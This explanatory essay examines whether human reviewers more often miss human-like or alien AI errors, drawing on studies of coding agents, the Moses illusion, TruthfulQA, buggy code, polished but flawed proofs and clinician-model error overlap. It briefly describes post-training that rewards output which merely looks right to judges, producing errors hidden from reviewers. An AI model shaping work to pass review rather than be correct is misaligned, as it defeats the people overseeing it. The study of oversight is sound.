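# Whether human-like or alien AI errors are harder for human reviewers to catch

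## What it means for a reviewer to catch an AI error

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. For example, a programmer reads AI-written code before adding it to a product, and a lawyer looks up the cases that a chatbot cited in a draft motion. The reviewer can correct the work or reject it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots tell their customers to double-check the answers. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

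There are two opposed accounts of which errors reviewers miss. One is that they miss human-like errors, which a competent person might also make on the same task. The other is that they miss alien, or unfamiliar, errors, which a competent person would be unlikely to make. An error can resemble a human one in where it falls, what it asserts, how it looks on the page or what caused it, and it can do so in some of these ways and not others. To compare the two accounts, it helps to know how AI systems come to make errors and what a reviewer has to do to catch one.

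### Language models and the people who check them

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical connections, that takes in text and produces more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. During pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, many of them written by people. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the next prediction. The model learns patterns from what people have written, which includes many mistakes as well as knowledge, without anyone entering facts or rules by hand.

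Developers then refine the model in post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This improves the work if the judges can tell good work from bad, but if they can't, it rewards whatever looks right to them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises this worry about using AI for safety research. For mathematics and programming, developers also reward the model for answers that are verifiably correct.

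Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who use coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks over many steps. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company and most delegated fairly small tasks, so the interviews are better evidence of what habits exist than of how common they are. Some developers wrote standing instructions for the agent or agreed a plan with it beforehand, but few watched it work. They talked most about checking the code at the end. One described going through the changed lines file by file, looking first at the overall shape, then at the key features, then at smaller things. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

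Checking an agent's code is laborious, more so than checking one's own. Developers told interviewers that they had only a surface understanding of code they had not written. When they asked the agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

### Three routes to a miss

To catch an error, a reviewer must look at the part of the work that contains it, know enough to recognize it, and apply that knowledge while looking. How to prevent a miss depends on which of these is lacking. For example, more expertise doesn't help a reviewer who skips the page containing the error.

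Sometimes a reviewer lacks the knowledge to catch an error. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that when an agent used an unfamiliar code library, there was usually no choice but to trust it. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Careful reading did not make up for inexperience with the language. Students seem to be in a similar position. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that computer engineering students most often reported false AI output in coding and technical subjects, which they knew well. The study infers that they missed subtler errors elsewhere, which is plausible, although students can only report the errors they noticed.

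A reviewer may also hold the same false belief that the model has reproduced. This may be worse than ignorance, because the output then looks like confirmation. In an experiment reported in *More than true or false*, participants judged whether claims about socially disputed scientific topics were valid. They accepted 60% of the false claims that fitted their own beliefs, 46% of the neutral ones and 29% of those that went against their beliefs.

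A reviewer can also miss an error by failing to apply knowledge they have. The standard demonstration is the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that participants in the original experiments answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, even after a warning that some questions might contain a distortion. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a later study in which Duke undergraduates overlooked the error in 41% of such questions. The study included only students who later showed that they knew the right answer. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) found that even experts sometimes fail to apply what they know.

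According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), early or smaller language models made the same slip, often answering "two" to the Moses question. A reviewer skimming that answer could easily let it through without believing anything false about the Bible. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, can also keep reviewers from using what they know.

The remaining possibility is that the reviewer never examines the faulty part. Several interviewed developers treated the agreed plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed summaries of the changes. These are sensible ways to save time when an agent writes more than a person can read, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Still, if an error doesn't show up in the plan or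 the tests, reviewers may never read the code that contains it.

In other cases the information the reviewer needs is missing. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) discusses a search results page that showed extracted answers but left out context that changed their meaning. Nothing on the page indicated the omission, so the searcher would have had to follow a link out of curiosity and then notice what was missing from the extract.

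Radiology has a much older classification of this sort, based on eye movements. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, tracked the eyes of 17 radiologists as they searched 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a mass. In most of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the mass. Their gaze rested on it for less than half a second in a quarter of the misses and for longer in half of them. In the remaining quarter, their gaze never settled on the mass.

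Eye tracking cannot show whether someone who looked for a long time lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. In one experiment that Wolfe and colleagues recount, about 24 radiologists searched a lung scan for nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla some 48 times the size of an average nodule. The picture was not reported by 83% of the radiologists, and most of those who missed it had looked at or near it. It is safe to assume they knew a gorilla did not belong there, so in this case they failed to use knowledge they had.

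### Miss rates and escaped errors

The miss rate is the share of errors of a given kind that reviewers fail to catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 human-like errors, their miss rate for those errors is 25%. One kind of error is harder to catch than another if the same reviewers miss it at a higher rate under the same conditions.

An escaped error is one that is still in the work after review. The number of escaped errors depends on how many there were to begin with:

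escaped errors of a kind = errors of that kind × miss rate for that kind

Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs containing 100 errors, in the following invented proportions.

| | Human-like errors | Alien errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 40 | 60 |
| Miss rate | 50% | 40% |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 24 |

Human-like errors are harder to catch in this example, but reviewers miss more alien errors because the system made more of them. If there had been 50 alien errors, reviewers would have missed the same number of each kind (50 × 40% = 20). In general, reviewers miss more alien errors than human-like ones when the ratio of alien to human-like errors is greater than the human-like miss rate divided by the alien miss rate, which here is 50/40, or 1.25.

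A tally of the errors in finished work therefore cannot show which kind is harder to catch. Someone who found the 24 and the 20 might wrongly conclude that reviewers are worse at spotting alien errors. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing which errors were in the work before the review. One way to know is to plant errors and see whether reviewers find them, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as a running check on reviewers' attention. The result holds only for the kinds of error that were planted.

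How often people miss an error also depends on where it appears, what they are asked to do and how common errors are. In the Moses experiments, the share of answers that missed the wrong name fell from 52.3% to 26.5% when the researchers moved the name to the start of the sentence and asked participants to judge the sentence true or false. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people noticed a larger share of distortions when distortions were more common. Reviewers who rarely see errors may therefore become worse at catching the few that remain.

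A reviewer can also get a low miss rate by rejecting nearly everything. The experiment on beliefs shows a mild form of this. Participants accepted fewer false claims when the claims went against their beliefs, but they also accepted fewer true ones (59%, against 86% for true claims that fitted their beliefs). They separated true from false about equally well in both cases (a gap of 30 percentage points against 26). The difference was mostly in how willing they were to accept any claim. Comparing miss rates therefore means little without also considering how much correct work the reviewers rejected.

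A higher volume of output can raise both terms of the formula. Bowkis and colleagues observe that AI agents can produce research faster than people, so there are more errors in total, and that reviewers under pressure to keep up may catch a smaller share of them. If the system in the example produced 2,000 outputs at the same error rates, and haste raised the two miss rates to 60% and 50%, the number of escaped errors would rise from 44 to 108.

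The harm an error does is also separate from how hard it is to notice. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 774 cases of AI use, separately assesses how often errors occur, how severe their consequences are and how easily people can detect them. A fitness tracker's step miscount and an invented citation in a legal motion are both difficult to notice, but the miscount hardly matters, while the citation can do real damage. In the example above, if each escaped human-like error took ten hours to fix and each alien one took two, the 20 human-like errors would take 200 hours and the 24 alien ones only 48. With the repair times swapped, the alien errors would take six times as long to fix as the human-like ones.

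### The two positions

The two sides disagree about what share of each kind of error reviewers miss, though they do not always put it that way. One can accept part of each side's reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues, for instance, worry both about errors that resemble no human mistake and about training that leaves behind the errors people do not spot.

On the first position, human-like errors are harder to catch because the reviewer is liable to make them too. Model and reviewer have learned from much the same culture, so the reviewer may share a widespread false belief that appears in the output, and then has no reason to investigate it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses a similar concern about users, who may accept false content more readily when it agrees with what they already think. Training on human approval could make this worse, since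 raters can only mark down the mistakes they recognise. An alien error, by contrast, should look odd to anyone who knows the subject.

On the opposing view, alien errors are harder to catch because reviewers look for the wrong signs. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors are set apart by their weirdness rather than their frequency or severity. People can roughly predict where other people will make mistakes, which tend to happen at the edge of their knowledge or when they are tired, often with some admission of doubt. Proofreading, double-entry bookkeeping and many other checks were developed to deal with such mistakes. An AI system may instead fail on something easy, in the middle of good work, and in the same confident tone as the rest. A reviewer who concentrates on the parts a human author would have found difficult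 may then miss the error, even if it would be obvious once pointed out.

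## What makes an error human-like or alien

An AI error can resemble a person's in where it occurs, what it asserts, how it is presented or what caused it. The two sides of the debate have different properties in mind when they call errors human or inhuman. The argument about shared misconceptions concerns what an error asserts, while the argument about reviewers who look for the wrong signs concerns where errors occur and how they look on the page.

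People get 7 × 8 wrong more often than 2 × 2, so an error on 7 × 8 is human-like in place, meaning that it falls on a task people also tend to get wrong. The answer 54 is human-like in content because people do give wrong answers of that sort (54 is 6 × 9, a near neighbour in the table), while 12,000 is alien in content. An error is human-like in presentation if it comes with the signs that a person making the same error would show, such as a pause, a crossing-out or an "I think". Cause is whatever produced the error. A child who answers 54 has probably mixed up two entries in the table, while a model might give the same answer because its training data included a misprinted worksheet.

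Any of the four can change without the others. A model that answers 12,000 fails where people fail, but gives an answer no person would give. A model that answers 54 because of the misprint makes the same mistake as a child, but for a different reason.

### Place and content in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition have measured place most directly. They show the same pictures to people and to a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category, and record which pictures each gets right. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of classifiers on pictures unlike those they learned from, summarizes the comparison with a measure called error consistency:

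κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The person and the classifier agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. κ is 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their failures overlap only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a classifier gets 90 right. By chance, they would both be right on 72 and both wrong on 2, so they would agree on 74. If they are in fact both wrong on 5, they agree on 80, and κ is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. *LAION-C* found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and models, so their errors overlap more than chance predicts, but far from completely.

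A low κ does not always mean that the classifier fails on pictures that people get right. Even if all ten of its errors in the example fell on pictures that the person also got wrong, κ would reach only 0.62. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that the highest possible κ depends on the gap in accuracy between the classifier and the person, and that models now outperform people on some kinds of distorted pictures. κ also ignores which wrong answer each one gives, so if a person calls a cat a dog and the classifier calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

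*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) examined both where errors occur and what they are. It compared three sets of human labels with the answers of 13 classifiers on 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Every classifier was more accurate (84.5% to 90%) than the people (about 82%).

When the researchers then ranked the photographs by how hard the classifiers found them, human accuracy hardly varied. A line relating accuracy to the classifiers' confidence had a slope of 0.11 for people and 1.00 for classifiers. When they ranked the photographs by how many classifiers got each one right, the slopes were 0.08 and 1.00. But when they ranked them by how long people took to label them, or by how much people disagreed, both people and classifiers did worse on the harder ones.

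The pictures that people find hard are hard for classifiers too, but classifiers also fail on many pictures that give people no special trouble. Some of their errors are therefore human-like in where they occur, and others are alien. People were less accurate than the classifiers overall, but more accurate on the pictures where the classifiers had low confidence. This is encouraging for human review, though the people in this study labelled the pictures without seeing the classifier's answer and might have done worse if they had seen it first.

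Classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, but these only weakly matched people's mistakes. But two people sometimes gave different wrong answers to the same picture, so an answer can be human-like in content without matching what any particular person said.

The classifiers learned from human labels, nearly a fifth of which were wrong, but their errors still did not resemble those of the people who supplied the labels. Training on people's mistakes evidently does not guarantee human-like errors. This result may not apply to other systems, because Liu and colleagues used training methods designed to limit the effect of wrong labels. Those methods may have filtered out human errors that an ordinary classifier would have learned.

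### Copied bugs and strange bugs

Research on computer code seems at first to support both sides. Some studies find that models repeat programmers' bugs character for character, and others find that models make bugs programmers hardly ever make.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 546 bugs that programmers had made, and later fixed, in open-source Java projects. The researchers gave each model the code leading up to each faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared the first line it wrote with the buggy and corrected versions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, reproduced the bug exactly in 152 cases and the correction exactly in 151. In one case, a programmer had written p1 twice in code meant to step through two paths, p1 and p2, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, made the same mistake.

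Of GPT-4o's lines that were closer to the bug than to the correction, 83% copied the bug exactly. For the other six models, the share ranged from 15% to 51%. These percentages exclude lines that resembled neither version, and GPT-4o wrote 185 of those. Some may have contained new bugs, and others may have been correct code written differently. The study compared the text of single lines, which could not be run, so it does not show what share of all the models' bugs were human ones.

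The copied bugs are human-like in both content and location, but the location is human-like only because the researchers chose places where programmers had already made mistakes. The cause is probably different from a human's. A programmer who writes p1 twice has most likely duplicated a line and forgotten to change it, whereas Guo and colleagues think the models had memorized faulty code from their training data. The researchers found similar patterns with newer bugs that were less likely to be in that data, so memorization may not be the whole explanation.

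*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) started from programming tasks rather than known bugs. It sorted the bugs in 333 faulty Python functions, written by three models that are now long out of date, into ten patterns. The most common were misinterpretations of the task (21%) and missing corner cases (15%), where the code works except in unusual situations. For example, a function that checked whether an address referred to the user's own computer recognized the standard addresses but not the computer's own name.

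Many of the other bugs were strange. About 10% of the labels were for calls to functions or objects that did not exist, and another 10% were for "silly mistakes", such as an if–else statement with the same instruction in both branches. A further 8% were for steps the task did not require. Tambon and colleagues consider all three kinds rare in human code, partly because programmers' editing software flags many of them.

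They also asked 34 practitioners and researchers about each pattern. On a five-point scale of how hard each was to diagnose, only the pattern of missing corner cases scored above the midpoint. Respondents also rated missing corner cases and misinterpretations as most like a developer's own mistakes. One said they would forget about IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses, and so would miss the same omission in a model's code. This is what the first position predicts, since the reviewer misses the error for the same reason a human author would make it.

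The survey supports that position less strongly than it seems to. It recorded opinions about how hard bugs were to find, not how often people missed each kind. It also measured human-likeness with a question about complexity, which defined "trivial" as something a decent programmer would not do. Anyone who rated a bug as complex was therefore also rating it as human-like, and complex bugs are likely to be harder to find whoever makes them.

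One of the strange patterns was also harder to diagnose than most. In an example from Tambon and colleagues, a model had to return a program's option flags as a line of text, and it also sorted them alphabetically. A programmer would rarely add that step unasked, but the code looks sensible, so a reviewer has to compare it with the request to catch the error.

The two studies are compatible because one sampled places where people had failed and the other sampled a general set of tasks. A single model can make both kinds of error. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on Codex, one of the models that Tambon and colleagues examined. That research found mistakes common in human code, as well as duplicated blocks and irrelevant helper functions.

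How different the two sets of bugs appear also depends on how narrow the categories are. Almost any two bugs differ if the categories are narrow enough, but a broad category such as forgotten corner cases includes mistakes by both people and models. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a much larger comparison in Python and Java, found that the most frequent defects in AI code followed substantially different patterns from those in human code. However, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) warns that checking tools for different languages may label the same underlying defect differently.

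### Elementary errors in expert-looking proofs

In mathematics, the main complaint about AI errors has been how they are presented. In a 2025 interview (*Transcript for Terence Tao*, Lex Fridman Podcast), the mathematician Terence Tao said that errors in AI-generated proofs are often "really subtle and then when you spot them, they're really stupid", and that no human would have made them. "Subtle" here describes how the error looks in context, and "stupid" describes what it asserts. He thought training was partly responsible because it had taught models to produce text that looks correct. By contrast, readers can usually tell quickly when a human proof is bad.

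Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, give the claim that all odd numbers are prime (9 is not) as an example of an elementary mistake in an otherwise polished argument. They describe how experienced mathematicians judge a proof by its "smell" before checking the individual steps. This works fairly well for human proofs, because authors who lack the intuition to get the mathematics right also tend to write in ways that arouse suspicion. A model can write like an expert without reasoning like one, so polished writing is much weaker evidence that its proof is correct.

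Tao's view of the tools became more favourable in 2026. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's forum, reports that Tao told a conference in March that AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in those fields. He still warned that the weak step in a polished argument can be hard to see, and recommended checking proofs line by line with software such as Lean.

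In August, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) cited a test in which experts passed at least one AI solution to each of seven out of ten unpublished research problems. The essay's criticism of AI writing applies to correct proofs as well as faulty ones. Proofs written by people usually keep some "natural friction" in the parts the writer found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful intermediate result, which shows readers where to slow down. Too much polish removes this friction, so routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Tao also finds that AI-written mathematics often covers trivial points at length and the most original ones too quickly.

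These observations come from an expert reader, are not based on a count, and cover only the errors that the reader noticed. But others have reported much the same. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, describes the first round of First Proof, an earlier stage of the test that Tao cites. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, said that one was tempted to exclaim, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Howlett adds that models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, where it is easy to miss.

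Abouzaid's qualification is important because a child who has met 3, 5 and 7 might well conclude that all odd numbers are prime. But that child could not have written the rest of the proof, and the mistake is alien for someone with the knowledge needed to write it.

An error that is alien when compared with specialists' mistakes can also be human-like when compared with those of people outside the field. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician says that every model they had asked made the same subtle mistake. The models assumed that a theory that holds for ordinary categories, a type of abstract structure, works the same way for certain infinite-dimensional ones. Specialists know that it doesn't, but a good mathematician from another field might easily extend a familiar rule too far, and as a reviewer might then accept the model's clearly written argument.

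### The same label on different cases

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) caution that when a model shows a bias named after a human one, such as overconfidence or anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information), this does not prove that the model and its reviewer will fail on the same cases. A doctor anchors by fixating on a first impression, while a language model can produce a similar result, plausibly because of what its prompt contains and in what order. Amoei and colleagues note separately that rearranging the same clinical information can change a model's accuracy.

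Suppose a patient tells the doctor about chest pain and only later mentions a cough, while the typed note given to the model begins with the cough. The doctor diagnoses heart disease and the model a chest infection. Both have anchored on the first symptom, but if the patient has one of these two illnesses, only one of the diagnoses is wrong. If the note had listed the symptoms in the order the patient gave them, the doctor and the model might have made the same error, though for different reasons.

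Errors with different causes can also fall on the same cases because those cases are hard. Amoei and colleagues cite research on breast screening in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult to diagnose were also difficult for AI. The causes themselves sometimes overlap, since a model trained on medical writing may absorb the rules of thumb that mislead doctors. To predict whether a particular doctor will catch a particular model's errors, someone has to compare their mistakes on the same patients, because knowing the name of a bias, or even its mechanism, is not enough.

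### Classifying the hard cases

The table classifies five kinds of error in each of the four senses. The entries describe typical examples and compare the AI with a person competent at the task.

| Error | Place | Content | Presentation | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common myth, repeated fluently | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like | Partly human-like |
| An absurd claim, made with full confidence | Usually alien | Alien | Alien | Usually alien |
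| An elementary false step in a polished proof | Alien | Alien | Alien | Alien |
| A copied human bug | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like | Alien |
| A diagnosis anchored on the first symptom | Varies | Human-like | Human-like | Alien |

A myth repeated by a model comes closest to being human-like in every respect. People who believe a myth usually repeat it without hesitation, so the model's fluency isn't unusual. The cause is similar too, since both the person and the model picked up the belief from what other people say. A bug copied from human code is almost as familiar to a reviewer, because the original also looked good enough for its programmers to release.

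Suppose a travel assistant makes the absurd claim that the drive from Paris to Lyon takes four minutes. It has failed on an easy question, with an answer no competent person would give, and without the hesitation one would expect from somebody so confused. The false step in the proof has nearly the same entries in the table, yet a mathematician could read past it, while most travellers would notice the four-minute drive at once. This is because the travel claim stands alone as the answer to a question, so the reader is bound to consider it, whereas the false step is one line among hundreds in a text that reads like an expert's work throughout.

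Much of the dispute about which errors are harder to catch comes from treating these senses as one. The case that human-like errors are harder rests mainly on content, while the opposing case, as Schneier and Sanders make it, rests mainly on place and presentation. The two arguments concern different stages of review, since place and presentation affect whether a reviewer examines the faulty part closely, and content affects whether they then recognize the error. Cause matters less to a reviewer who sees only the finished work, but it helps in predicting where the next error will fall.

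The false step in the polished proof fits neither position well. If alien errors looked odd to anyone who knows the subject, mathematicians would catch this one easily. They do recognize it as soon as they consider it, but nothing in the writing prompts them to stop there. The error is also simpler than one might expect of something that escapes an expert. A reviewer who misses it would gain little from more mathematical knowledge, since they already know that 9 is not prime. Checking every line would help, including the lines that look too simple to be wrong.

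## Why errors that match human misconceptions can pass review

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. When researchers asked GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it gave the same false answer. A reviewer who believed it too would see nothing to correct. The argument that human-like errors are harder to catch generalizes from cases like this one:

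1. Language models absorb false beliefs that are common in human writing.
2. Reviewers hold some of the same beliefs.
3. Reviewers do not flag a statement that they take to be true.
4. Reviewers therefore miss these errors more often than others.

"Human-like" here describes what an error asserts. The conclusion that human-like errors are harder to catch holds only if reviewers catch a larger share of other errors, which the premises do not establish.

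### Myths in the training data

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat popular falsehoods in *TruthfulQA*. They used 817 short questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. They kept 437 questions from a first batch after discarding those that the largest version of GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted.

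The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answering 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a human. The human figure comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and about two minutes for each. That figure shows that the answers are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how many people believe the myths.

Larger models gave fewer truthful answers. With the standard prompt, the share of truthful answers fell from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 20% for the largest, which was 500 times the size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

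Only 14% of the smallest version's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 18% for the largest. The smallest version was truthful more often overall because about 23% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with 2% for the largest. As the models grew, they made more definite statements, and most of these were false.

Lin and colleagues argue that training a model to predict human text favours false sentences that people often write. Larger models predict human text better, so they can be more likely to repeat these falsehoods. Other errors occur because a model has not learned enough, and one would expect larger models to make fewer of them. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. To check whether odd wording explained the larger models' false answers, the researchers changed one to three words in each question so that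 it asked for ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions.

The trend soon reversed. Later models scored higher, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. In the newer model families, the largest versions were improving again. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with two answer choices and described Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, as probably close to human performance. Even models without post-training now seem to improve with size. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA* (2026), a list of benchmark results, gives scores of about 80 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 82 for Qwen3-235B, two large open models.

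These scores are hard to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, such as an answer's length and how much it hedges, also help separate true from false answers in the two-choice version. Models may not be using such cues, since nearly all of them did better with two options than with the original set, which had more cues. But developers may have used the questions, or similar ones, to improve their models. A high score therefore shows that a model avoids well-known myths, but not whether it has learned false beliefs that no test covers.

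Findings differ by subject. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found that language models repeated myths about autism more than people did. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found the opposite for popular psychology, including the beliefs that handwriting reveals personality and that people are either left-brained or right-brained. The web contains both myths and their refutations, so a model could learn either. In *TriEval* (2026), the questions that models most often got wrong were about widely repeated cultural myths, but the test used only 30 questions, all from a benchmark of misconceptions.

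There is better evidence that models' wrong answers resemble people's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, got a question wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong answer 59.3% of the time and their least popular one about 16% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced 33% for each. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, showed almost the same pattern (51.6% and 16%). A good teacher would still catch these mistakes because they don't share the students' misconceptions.

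### How many reviewers share the belief

How much a misconception raises the miss rate depends on how many reviewers hold it:

miss rate = (share who believe it × miss rate among believers) + (share who do not × miss rate among the rest)

Suppose that reviewers who hold the misconception behind an error miss it 95% of the time, and other reviewers miss it 30% of the time. If 15% of reviewers hold the misconception, the overall miss rate is 0.15 × 95% + 0.85 × 30%, or about 40%. If 35% hold it, the miss rate is about 53%. The misconception makes a reviewer who holds it much more likely to miss the error, but it raises the overall miss rate only modestly unless many reviewers hold it.

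The misconceptions that AI errors match are often not widespread. In the survey reported in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, 15.2% of people agreed that autistic people have no empathy, 13.5% that they are all the same, and 35% that they cannot keep up with school. Most of the public could correct a model that made any of these claims, and presumably an even larger share of specialists could. A myth can appear in writing often enough for a model to learn it even though most reviewers would reject it.

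Almost by definition, people do not flag claims they believe. The example uses 95% rather than 100% because there are exceptions. Reviewers may catch an error they believe if they have to find a source for every claim, or if they run code they expect to work and it fails. Already believing a specific claim is also different from finding that it fits one's views. In the experiment on disputed scientific topics, participants still rejected 40% of the false claims that fitted their beliefs.

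The argument is strongest when the misconception comes from the reviewer. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real health questions that rested on a false assumption. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but also went along with it in 73%, so it did both in at least 61%. The person who asked the question is often the only one who will check the answer. In those cases, the only reviewer already believes the assumption, however rare that belief is in the population or the training data.

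### Errors that fit well enough

Even reviewers who know the truth can miss an error if it closely resembles what they expect to read. In the formula, this resemblance raises the miss rate among reviewers who do not hold the false belief.

The main evidence is the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", even though the Ark was Noah's. In Erickson and Mattson's original 1981 experiments, participants answered about half of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong with them.

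The illusion depends on how similar the wrong name is to the right one. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts that Erickson and Mattson also tried other names, including Adam, Abraham and Nixon. The more closely a name was related to Noah in meaning, the more people missed the error, and with Nixon the illusion disappeared. Later researchers found that similar sounds also strengthen the illusion, for example when the two names have the same number of syllables.

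One explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only part of a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. They accept a question about Moses taking animals on the Ark because the Ark, the animals and an Old Testament figure all fit the story of Noah, but they would notice the error if the question named a president of the United States.

The participants might have been humouring the experimenter or not trying very hard. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* tested both possibilities in four experiments with 914 people. Participants chose between the trapped answer (the one that would be right if the question were not distorted), another wrong answer, "don't know" and an option for questions that could not be answered, which was the correct choice for every distorted question. Students in the first experiment still gave the trapped answer to 49% of the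 distorted questions. In the second, participants later had to name the right person or thing. They had given the trapped answer to 52% of the distorted questions whose facts they knew, against 54% of all distorted questions.

In two of the experiments, some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. On average they gave 7.78 trapped answers to 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.92 among participants without the incentive. They said "don't know" more often but did not give reliably more correct answers. The money seems to have made them more cautious without making them better at noticing the wrong name. Penalizing reviewers for missed errors might have the same effect.

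The illusion disappeared with Nixon, which supports the other half of the case, that reviewers easily spot outlandish errors. But participants responded to one short sentence at a time, unlike a reviewer with a long document.

An error can also match what a reviewer expects without being human-like. An invented court case with a plausible name, court and date looks like a real citation to a lawyer, although very few lawyers would make one up. The experiments therefore show that plausible errors get past people who know better, but only some plausible errors are human-like. A shared misconception is plausible to anyone who holds it, but many of a language model's fabrications are plausible too, because training favours text that resembles what people write.

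### Counting errors on the same cases

If people and models share misconceptions, they should tend to be wrong on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose measuring this overlap before a hospital adopts a model. In their hypothetical example, a clinician and a model separately diagnose the same 1,000 patients. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%.

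| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of all cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven patients. In the example, both are wrong for 15 patients, 2.1 times as many. With only 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the share of joint errors is 0.9% to 2.5%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.5.

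A clinician reviewing the model's answers needs to be right when the model is wrong. The clinician errs on 15 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, or 20%, compared with 9.5% of all cases. This weakens review because the clinician is less reliable on the cases that need correcting, but the clinician would still have been right about the other 60.

The error-consistency measure κ, from image-recognition research, would be only 0.10 here. The two agree in 86% of cases, but they would agree in 84.4% by chance, mostly because both are usually right. Joint errors can therefore double even when κ is near zero.

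The table does not show whether the clinician and the model made the same wrong diagnosis. If a patient has heart failure and the clinician would have diagnosed asthma, a model diagnosis of pneumonia may prompt a second look, but nothing will prompt one if the model's diagnosis is also asthma. Shared misconceptions produce such matching errors, and the count of 15 could include any number of them.

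### Hard cases can produce joint errors without shared beliefs

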